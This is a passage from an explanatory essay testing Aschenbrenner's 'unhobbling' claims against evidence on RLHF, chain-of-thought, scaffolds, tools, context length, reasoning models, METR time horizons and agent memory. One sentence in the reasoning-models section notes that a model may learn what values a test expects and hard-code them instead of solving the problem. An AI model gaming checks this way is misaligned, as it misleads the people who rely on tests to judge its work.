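2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

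The reward model turns scores into predictions about people. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The fit can't be perfect, because two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

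In the third step, OpenAI also penalized the model for making an answer much more likely than the model from the first step would have. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two of the researchers spent an hour each competing to find the best text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts. When GPT-3 was given the winning text, which included solved examples, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, so good prompting closed some of the gap but not most of it.

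Aschenbrenner correctly reports this result as being "in terms of human rater preference", which is different from ability. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt in French asks for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered with more story prompts, and InstructGPT wrote the story. Any rater would prefer the story, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 was unable to write one. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 can do many such tasks with careful enough prompting.

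InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%), but its training lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the third step of training.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a cleaner comparison. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to both the base model and the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. For example, the score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

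This is some of the best evidence that the word "unhobbling" suits RLHF, since the model became far more useful without knowing noticeably more. But it covers only multiple-choice questions, where the model produces little more than a letter and a tendency to ramble does little harm. OpenAI said written answers would be hard to compare fairly because its collection method probably favoured a model that follows instructions. On METR's agent tasks, where a model has to follow instructions for many steps, post-training made a difference of about 25 points.

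RLHF removed the base model's tendency to continue a document when the user wanted an answer. By OpenAI's figures, its first and third steps together took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. In 2026, developers still train models on human preferences, along with automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

### Writing out the steps

Even a model that tries to answer the question may do badly if it has to give the answer at once. Jason Wei, whose list of emergent abilities had impressed Clark, worked on this problem at Google. His 2022 paper with Wang and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of showing a model solved examples. Ordinary few-shot prompting gives a question and its answer in each example, and chain-of-thought prompting adds the steps between them.

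"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first gives an example problem about tennis balls. When the example included only its final answer, 11, the model answered the cafeteria problem with 27. When the example also showed the steps leading to 11, the same model wrote that the cafeteria had 23 − 20 = 3 apples left, then 3 + 6 = 9 after buying more, which is correct.

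Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples and used them on several sets of problems. The table shows the share of problems that three sizes of Google's PaLM model solved on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

| PaLM parameters | Answers only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest model beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for these problems and paired with a verifier. The smallest did slightly worse with chain-of-thought. Small models wrote fluent working that made no sense, so the technique helped only if the model could already reason fairly well. It also made little difference on easy problems. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation questions with or without it.

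Writing out the steps might help only because it gives the model more computation, since a model does a fixed amount of work for each token it writes. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation for the problem. On GSM8K, LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% with ordinary prompting, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with chain-of-thought. It scored 6.1% when the working came after the answer, so reminding the model of relevant knowledge wasn't enough. In Aschenbrenner's comparison with a person doing a hard sum, writing down the working seems to matter more than having extra time, although a short row of dots adds little time.

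The examples might still have taught the model something about how to solve word problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ruled this out by using no examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of InstructGPT from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight solved examples without written reasoning had raised it to only 33.8% and 15.6%.

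InstructGPT had been through post-training, so some of its ability could have come from that. But the largest PaLM model, which had not, improved almost as much, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The five-word prompt contains no arithmetic, so whatever the models needed to solve these problems must already have been in their weights. This makes it the clearest case of unhobbling on Aschenbrenner's list.

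The gain is also narrow. On two sets of commonsense questions, Kojima and colleagues found no real improvement, and on one of them the score fell by at least four points. Aschenbrenner claims a gain equivalent to more than ten times the compute "on math/reasoning problems". Davidson and colleagues made a similar estimate of over nine times, but their estimate for newer models was much lower.

Wei and colleagues also gave an example of why a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Despite their best efforts, two of them could not write a chain of thought that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

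Users no longer need the five words for most problems, because developers now train models to reason at length without being asked.

### Software around the model

Aschenbrenner described scaffolding as an enhanced form of chain-of-thought, in which one model makes a plan, another proposes solutions and another criticises them. He cited two programming results in support, but neither isolates the effect of the scaffold.

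The first result concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI published with Codex. Aschenbrenner wrote that "simple scaffolding" lets GPT-3.5 outperform an unscaffolded GPT-4. His source was probably *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng from the spring of 2024. Ng reported that GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67.0% when they wrote each program in one go. In an agent loop, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%.

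The figure of 95.1% matches the best result in *Debug like a Human* (2024), which introduced a debugging scaffold called LDB. LDB divides a program into short blocks, runs it on the sample tests that come with the problem and records the value of every variable after each block. The model reads these records, judges which block went wrong and rewrites the program. It can do this up to ten times. Hidden tests then determine whether the program is correct.

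When GPT-3.5 both wrote and debugged the programs, LDB raised its score from 73.8% to 82.9%. The score reached 95.1% when GPT-3.5 instead debugged programs that GPT-4 had written using another scaffold, Reflexion. In *Reflexion* (2023), the model writes its own tests, runs its program on them, notes in words what went wrong and tries again. 91.5% of those programs were already correct, so GPT-3.5's debugging added only 3.6 points.

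GPT-3.5 on its own with LDB still scored 82.9%, well above the 67.0% that Ng gave for GPT-4, but the two figures come from different set-ups. Before any debugging, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% in Ng's comparison and 73.8% in the LDB study, which used its own prompts and included the sample tests in them. In the LDB study's set-up, a later version of GPT-4 scored 87.2% without a scaffold, higher than GPT-3.5 with one.

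A month after Aschenbrenner's essay, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University published a fairer comparison in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They reran several scaffolds on one version of HumanEval, usually five times each, and recorded their cost. They also tested two very simple alternatives. "Retry" has the model write the program again, up to five times, if the program fails the sample tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's choices more random as the attempts go on.

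| System | Newer models | Cost of one run | June 2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with LDB | 80.2% | $0.63 | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 80.4% | $9.49 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 with LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 | 91.2% |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% |
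| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% |

In this comparison, GPT-4 alone beats every scaffold that uses only GPT-3.5, with both the newer and the older models. The scaffolds added between 2 and 7 points to GPT-3.5, while replacing it with GPT-4 added 11 to 16. Kapoor and colleagues also reran the combination that had scored 95.1%, in which GPT-3.5 debugs Reflexion's programs, and got 88.9%. Aschenbrenner's claim about HumanEval therefore doesn't hold when the models are compared on equal terms. The result also weakens Davidson and colleagues' estimate that LATS was worth more than ten times the training compute, because that estimate relied on GPT-3.5 with LATS beating GPT-4.

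Warming, a simple method, did as well as the best scaffold for less than half the cost. LATS scored slightly lower than GPT-4 alone and cost about 70 times as much. When a scaffold does help on HumanEval, the benefit may come mostly from making several attempts and being able to tell which ones fail. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning, reflection and debugging caused the gains, though they thought such methods might still help with harder programming.

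Aschenbrenner's other result is from SWE-bench, a harder programming test that gives an AI system a real bug report or request from an open-source project and checks its changes by running the project's tests. He wrote that GPT-4 solves about 2% of these tasks, and that "with Devin's agent scaffolding it jumps to 14-23%". Devin is a coding agent from the company Cognition, whose *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reports a score of 13.86%, against a previous record of 1.96%. Earlier systems had reached 4.80% when told which files to edit, but Devin did not get that help.

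Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* says that Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks, a random quarter of the benchmark. The margin of error on a sample this size is about 3 points, so luck can't explain the jump from 2% to 14%. But the 2% is the score of the best earlier system of any kind, so some of the jump could come from a different or better-trained model rather than from the scaffold. To isolate the scaffold's effect, Cognition would have had to run the model inside Devin with and without the rest of Devin.

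The SWE-bench result is still more convincing than the one on HumanEval, because nobody can repair a large project without finding the right files, changing them and testing the changes. A model that has to answer in one pass can't test its changes, and scaffolding removes this limit. The size of the effect remains uncertain. By 2025, when Claude Opus 4 did nearly as well with a command line as with extra help, a plain scaffold was enough for most of these tasks. In 2026 scaffolds are a routine part of coding products.

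### Tools

A language model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The request might name a calculator and give it a sum. When the software around the model detects a request, it pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the result into the text. The model then continues writing with the result as part of its input. It can use a web browser in the same way, first requesting a search, then reading the results and requesting one of the pages. If it writes a program, the software runs the program and returns the output or an error message.

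Aschenbrenner gave no figures for tools. He asked readers to imagine people without calculators or computers, and noted that ChatGPT could by then browse the web and run some code.

In the chain-of-thought study, some models set up a problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Wei and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which a calculator program redid every equation in the model's working and carried the corrected numbers forward. On a set of fairly easy word problems, UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, improved from 19.1% to 42.7%. The largest PaLM improved only from 93.3% to 93.5%, because it had been making few such mistakes.

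The researchers in this experiment applied the calculator to finished answers, so the models didn't call it themselves. A model that chooses its own tools has to learn when a tool would help and how to call it. Davidson and colleagues describe two early examples of such models, Toolformer and WebGPT.

Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with almost 7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. It also outperformed OPT, a model that had taken about 7 times as much, on general questions.

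Learning to use the tools took very little training. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 262 million tokens. With 6 billion parameters, the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2.62 × 10⁸) ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The original training had taken 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so teaching the model to use tools added less than 0.1%.

WebGPT's developers fine-tuned it to answer factual questions with a web browser and to cite the pages it used. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved performance on a question-answering test as much as increasing training compute more than 13-fold would have, and that it required about 0.01% extra training.

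These gains are real, but they come from the model and its tools together. Toolformer's advantage over GPT-3 in arithmetic came from passing problems to a calculator, not from being better at arithmetic itself. Tools let a model rely on more than its weights, which helps with tasks that a simple program does perfectly and with facts newer than its training data. As of 2026, search and code execution are standard features of the main chatbots.

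### Longer contexts

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including what the user has given it and what it has written so far. *Situational Awareness* traces its growth from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 32,000 with GPT-4 and more than a million with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the window grew from about 1,500 words to about 750,000.

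Context windows were short partly because long ones require a lot of computation. In the standard design, the network compares each token with all the tokens before it. If the window becomes 500 times longer, as it did between GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the number of comparisons needed to process a full window grows by a factor of about 250,000. Developers had to find ways to do this work with less computation.

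Aschenbrenner cites a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google's researchers put a Kalamang grammar book and dictionary into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window. According to Aschenbrenner, the model then learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

Unlike GPT-3's French, Gemini's Kalamang can't have come from its training, because there was hardly any Kalamang to train on. The model had the general ability to use a grammar and a dictionary, and the longer window let people give it the books. So the limit here was on how much new information a model could receive.

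Aschenbrenner writes in his main text that the model learned "a new language", but the test only measures translation with the reference books in the context window. Once they are removed, the model is no better at Kalamang than before. He makes a similar point in a footnote, where he writes that there is no equivalent way to move what a model learns in context "back to the weights".

He also argues that more context works like a large gain in compute efficiency, because a small model with 100,000 relevant tokens can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. His evidence is a Google chart showing that perplexity falls as Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash receive more context. This happens because the next sentence of a long document is easier to predict for a model that has the earlier text. The chart supports the conclusion that context can partly make up for size in prediction,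 but it doesn't show that the smaller model would also do better at a task such as fixing a bug in the same document.

According to Aschenbrenner, the longer context windows of 2024 improved models' reading more than their writing. Windows of around a million tokens have since become common among leading models.

### Later training of GPT-4

The last item on the list is OpenAI's continued work on GPT-4 after its release. Aschenbrenner reported that by mid-2024, GPT-4's score had risen from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. He wrote that people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80% on GPQA, while those from other fields did barely better than chance, even with half an hour and access to Google.

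The third result was a rise of nearly 100 points on a leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. A lead of 100 points means that people should prefer the higher-rated model about

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64%

of the time. Aschenbrenner noted that a similar difference separated Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from its much larger Claude 3 Opus, which cost about 50 times as much to use. Like InstructGPT's results, though, these ratings measure what people prefer.

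The gains on MATH and GPQA are better evidence of ability, since both tests have right answers. Aschenbrenner credited them to post-training that "unlocked latent model capability", citing John Schulman, who was in a good position to know. There are two reasons for some caution.

The base model may have changed. By April 2024 OpenAI was offering GPT-4 Turbo, which METR thought was probably built on a different base model. If the score of 72% belongs to a Turbo model, as the timing suggests, better pre-training may explain part of the improvement. The starting score also varies. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner gives GPT-4's score on MATH as 42.5% before release and 52.9% in early 2023.

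It is also hard to tell whether the training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. OpenAI's original RLHF had left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, whereas the later work apparently raised its MATH score by about 20 points. The tests differ, and problems that take many steps to solve leave more room for improvement than multiple-choice questions. But the later training may also have included a lot of mathematics practice, which can make a model better at mathematics as well as draw out the ability it already has.

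Researchers have studied this question by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model finds the right answer in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. If training then raises its success rate to 60%, its score with one attempt rises sixfold, but its score with 32 attempts can rise by only about three percentage points. Such training makes the model more consistent without extending what it can do. If the score with 32 attempts also rises a lot, the model is solving problems that it almost never solved before.

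*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the results of applying reinforcement learning directly to partly trained base models. Scores rose both with one attempt per problem and with 32, and the researchers concluded that the training had expanded what the models could do. They also found that models which solved more problems in several attempts before the training generally did better after it. Both findings make sense if reinforcement learning builds on what pre-training has produced and can also go beyond it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on GPT-4's successive versions, so it remains unknown how much of their improvement came from latent ability.

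Of the six items, this is the one that has grown most since 2024.

### What the evidence measures

| Item | Limit removed | Main evidence | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The model continues a text when the user wants an answer | Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | Raters' preference; GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams hardly changed |
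| Chain-of-thought | The model has to answer without any working | PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K; InstructGPT rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith | Correct answers from the same model with a different prompt |
| Scaffolding | The model has to finish in one pass, without testing its work | GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 on HumanEval; about 2% against 14% to 23% on SWE-bench | Correct programs from whole systems, with differences in the model or set-up as well as the scaffold |
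| Tools | The model has to rely on its weights for facts and arithmetic | Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, which took about 20 times the compute, on facts, mathematics and dates | Correct answers from a model and its tools together |
| Context length | The model can take in only a few pages | Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang from a grammar and dictionary | Use of new information while it is in the context window |
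| Later post-training of GPT-4 | Uncertain: unused ability, missing skills or both | About 50% to 72% on MATH and 40% to 50% on GPQA | Correct answers from successive versions, possibly with different base models |

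## Which limits were still to be removed, and what became of them?

Aschenbrenner thought these six changes were only a start. In *Situational Awareness* he called the models of 2024 "still incredibly hobbled" and listed five limits:

- They had no long-term memory.
- They couldn't use a computer, apart from a few separate tools.
- They mostly didn't think before they answered.
- They could mostly hold only short conversations. They couldn't go away for a week, research a problem and return with a long report.
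- They mostly weren't personalised, so they knew very little about a user's company or work.

He proposed three remedies. "Onboarding" would address the lack of memory and personalisation by putting a company's documents and messages into a very long context. More test-time compute, meaning more computation while the model works on a task, would let it think more deeply and take on longer tasks. Developers would also let a model operate a whole computer as a person does, instead of connecting it to one tool at a time. He expected that by the end of 2027 the result would look like a "drop-in remote worker".

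By December 2026, with about a year of the forecast left, developers had made the most progress on thinking and the least on memory.

### How much longer could a model think?

Aschenbrenner treated each token that a model generates as a word of inner monologue. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. A working week then comes to

100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens.

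He estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred tokens, and set out what longer thinking would amount to:

| Tokens used on a problem | Equivalent for a person | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 OOMs |
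| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

The rows are consistent with each other. At his rate, 300 tokens are three minutes of thought, and 3 million tokens, 10,000 times as many, are twelve and a half working weeks.

He called the unused room a "test-time compute overhang" because the hardware did not stop a model from generating millions of tokens. The price was not prohibitive either. OpenAI charged $60 per million generated tokens for GPT-4 at its launch, so a week of thought would have cost $14.40. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $40 per million for Claude Fable 5.2, at which the same week would cost $9.60. Running a real agent costs more, because the user also pays for everything the agent reads, and it may reread its own work many times.

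The models of 2024 were held back because they went off course. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, or about two working weeks by Aschenbrenner's estimate. Some of those tokens were probably spent on reading, though. The best agent still failed most of the tasks.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of how much extra thinking can substitute for extra training came from the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes by having them play Hex against themselves, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Before each move, the program searches through a tree of possible continuations, and a bigger tree takes more computation. Jones varied the size of the tree from 1 position to 512 for saved versions of the 9 × 9 players.

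The same network played better with a larger search tree. A network trained with 10 times the compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength. A factor of 15 is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner based his estimate on this ratio: 4 orders of magnitude more compute for thinking would be worth about 3 more for training. He compared that gain to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

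Jones was at first surprised that computation during play could be replaced so easily, but then suggested an explanation. During a game, a program has to solve only the position in front of it, whereas training has to prepare it for every position it might meet. A language model responding to a user likewise has only that user's problem to solve, so there is reason to expect some such exchange there too.

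The rate is much harder to carry over. Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 positions, a range of 2.7 OOMs, so a gain from 4 OOMs lies outside the tested range even in Hex. Each network's strength also followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew, eventually levelling off so that more search added almost nothing.

Hex also makes searching unusually easy because the program can work out exactly what position follows from any move. A model planning a month of work for a company can't work out exactly how a manager will react to a draft or whether a design will turn out to be a mistake in week three. If it gets something wrong early, more thinking may just build on the error. Jones wondered whether even the smoothness of the results was peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

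### Models that think before they answer

An early reader of the essay, writing in an online forum in 2024, thought test-time compute was both the most essential of the three remedies and the weakest. The gap between a chatbot and an agent seemed stubbornly large to this reader. Aschenbrenner wanted models to produce far more tokens while staying on track, but staying on track was the problem, and he said little about how to solve it beyond a sentence suggesting that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might help.

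This was a fair criticism of the essay, but it was soon out of date. In September 2024, three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. When OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, that December, the same reader conceded that models could turn more thinking time into better reasoning, and supposed that Aschenbrenner had known more than he could say. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only weeks before he published the essay, and he had added a footnote, "People are working on this though!", to his complaint that models don't think before they speak.

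Sholto Douglas, by then at Anthropic, returned to Patel's podcast in 2025 and said that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked" (Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*). He said this was because developers had begun to reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass a set of tests.

Human preferences are a less reliable signal for this purpose. Douglas said that people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend to favour longer ones. Automatic checks also have faults, since a model may find out what values a test expects and write them into its program instead of solving the problem.

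The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Douglas recalled that in research from around 2017, programs trained by reinforcement learning alone often made no progress for a long time while they worked out the basics of their environment. A pre-trained language model can already solve some problems, so it starts improving almost immediately. Aschenbrenner made a similar point to Patel in 2024, arguing that pre-training had done the hardest part. People still dispute how much of a reasoning model's skill was already in the base model.

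The remedy was the one Aschenbrenner foresaw, and it arrived sooner than he had told Patel it would, which was between "six months and three years." He was less accurate in expecting that the amount of training would be small. That was true at first, when spending on this kind of training was, as Patel recalled, something like $1 million, against hundreds of millions for a base model. But Douglas said that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and that every other company was also increasing its spending.

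Reasoning about one hard problem is also different from working on a project for weeks. Douglas thought in 2025 that the new training had been conclusively shown to work only in competitive programming and mathematics, and that nobody had yet demonstrated an agent that could keep working for a long time. A year earlier he had thought agents were held back by a lack of "nines of reliability", but now he thought the problem was that models lacked context and struggled with tasks that were vague or required a lot of exploration. His colleague Trenton Bricken still blamed the lack of reliability.

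### Longer tasks

METR has measured progress on long tasks more systematically than anyone else. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates a "horizon" differently from its 2024 protocol. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

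The horizon measures how big a job the model can do by how long a person would take, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

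In January 2026, the longest horizon so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too cautious. But the test was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

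In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks, including much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

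A working week is the fourth row of Aschenbrenner's table. If the horizon is 40 hours and keeps doubling at this rate, it will double almost four times by the end of 2027 and reach about three months of full-time work. That would match the bottom row of his table by the date he predicted, but only for the kinds of task METR uses, and models might succeed at those only half the time.

Three reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 help show how far to trust such a projection. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR treats as exact even where they come from a few attempts or a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The individual horizons were much less certain than this trend, and an error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either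 direction.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether equal proportional increases in time horizon are equally hard to achieve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same problem affects Aschenbrenner's table, in which each row is ten times the one above it and nothing indicates that some increases might be much harder than others.

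The strongest objection comes from data on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is expected, because METR's main set consists of self-contained, automatically scored tasks with clear instructions, and METR notes that agents do worse when tasks are messy. But a gap this large suggests that a model with a horizon of a week can't yet take over a typical week of somebody's job.

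Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits Douglas's account of the training. Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, and a month of independent work usually includes many decisions that no program can check.

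### Operating a computer

Aschenbrenner called using a computer "perhaps the most straightforward" of the three remedies. Models were becoming able to process images as well as text, so he expected developers would soon enable them to read a screen and use ordinary software, from video calls to programming tools.

Computer use was slower to work than reasoning. Douglas told Patel in 2025 that he had expected models to be a little better at it by then, though he considered this a temporary lapse. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of freelance work from that October, also suggests that the screen was still an obstacle. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. With 240 projects, that is about four completed against two, so the difference could be luck, but seeing the screen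 didn't help much.

Scores have since risen a long way on OSWorld, a test in which a model has to carry out tasks on a real computer system. A table of results in R&D World (2026), from June, gives these figures for a revised version called OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 |

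Anthropic's four models score within two points of one another on OSWorld-Verified, but they range from 69.2 to 80.3 on SWE-bench Pro, a hard programming test in the same table. OSWorld-Verified had probably become too easy to distinguish the best models. By September, according to the software company Vellum, reviewers were comparing new models on a successor, OSWorld 2.0.

On tasks like these, developers have largely removed the limit in the way Aschenbrenner expected, with models learning to use a computer "like a human would". But agents do much of their useful computer work without having to find buttons on a screen. Programming turned out not to require it, because Claude Code and similar products run commands and edit files directly, which suits a model trained on text.

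High scores on OSWorld also fall far short of all he predicted. They show that a model can carry out a task it has been given, but not whether it can take part in a meeting or decide which colleague to ask when the instructions make no sense.

### Memory and onboarding

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and isn't much use yet, having neither read the company's documents nor spoken to anyone on the team. A month later, the same employee is quite useful. Aschenbrenner suggested that very long context could give a model the background that an employee gains in that month.

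Context differs from memory, however. A model can use what is in its context window only while it is there. A lasting memory survives after the window is cleared, so what the model learned on Monday is available on Friday. In continual learning, experience changes the model's weights, so the model gets better at the job instead of just having more notes about it. Long context provides neither lasting memory nor continual learning, and removing the limits on Aschenbrenner's list would require at least lasting memory.

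His remedies also conflict, because a model's thinking takes up space in the same window as the company documents it reads. At his rate of 240,000 tokens a week, a window of a million tokens holds only about four weeks of thinking. A model that worked on something for three months would produce about 3 million tokens before it had read any documents. It would have to leave things out, write itself summaries, or learn in some more permanent way.

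Developers have mostly chosen notes. Chatbots save facts from earlier conversations and insert them into the context of new ones. OpenAI had begun testing such a feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, so Aschenbrenner's statement that models had no long-term memory was already slightly too strong. Coding agents can look up the files they need and save notes on what they find. In 2025, Bricken thought it remarkable that an agent could "go and fetch its own context", when a year earlier people had been copying text in and out of a chat window.

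Keeping notes helps only if the model keeps good ones and consults them at the right time. Bricken's example was a public experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon. Each new model got further, but he found it "kind of painful" to watch, and he thought the main problem was how well the model used its memory system.

Continual learning had progressed much less when Patel raised it in the same interview. He argued that an employee who makes a mistake gets an explanation from a manager and does better next time, whereas a model in training only gets a reward or doesn't. He asked whether developers would have to build a special training environment for every skill, which might take a decade. Bricken answered that people also depend on detailed feedback, such as weekly meetings with a manager or homework divided into small parts. Douglas saw it as a question of cost,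 since developers can pay people to design more detailed feedback or pay for more compute and let the model learn by trial and error.

Both answers are about how developers train a model before they release it. With reinforcement learning, a model practises and the lessons are stored in its weights, which long context can't achieve. But its developer chooses the exercises and every customer gets the same model, whereas a new employee's first month is valuable because it takes place at one particular company.

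Of Aschenbrenner's three remedies, this one has worked least as he described. Context windows were already getting longer when he wrote, and they continued to grow. The sceptical reader of 2024 had found long windows less helpful than expected, because models lost track of what they were doing however much text they could take in, and had thought computer access would help only a little for the same reason. Douglas's remark a year later that agents were short of context suggests a similar problem.

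METR's figures can't show how much has changed since, because METR designs its main set of tasks to require no knowledge of a particular workplace. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, though somebody who knows the project might finish it much faster. A rising time horizon therefore shows that models are getting better at work a new employee could do, but not whether they have become any better at learning about a workplace on the job.

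### The drop-in remote worker

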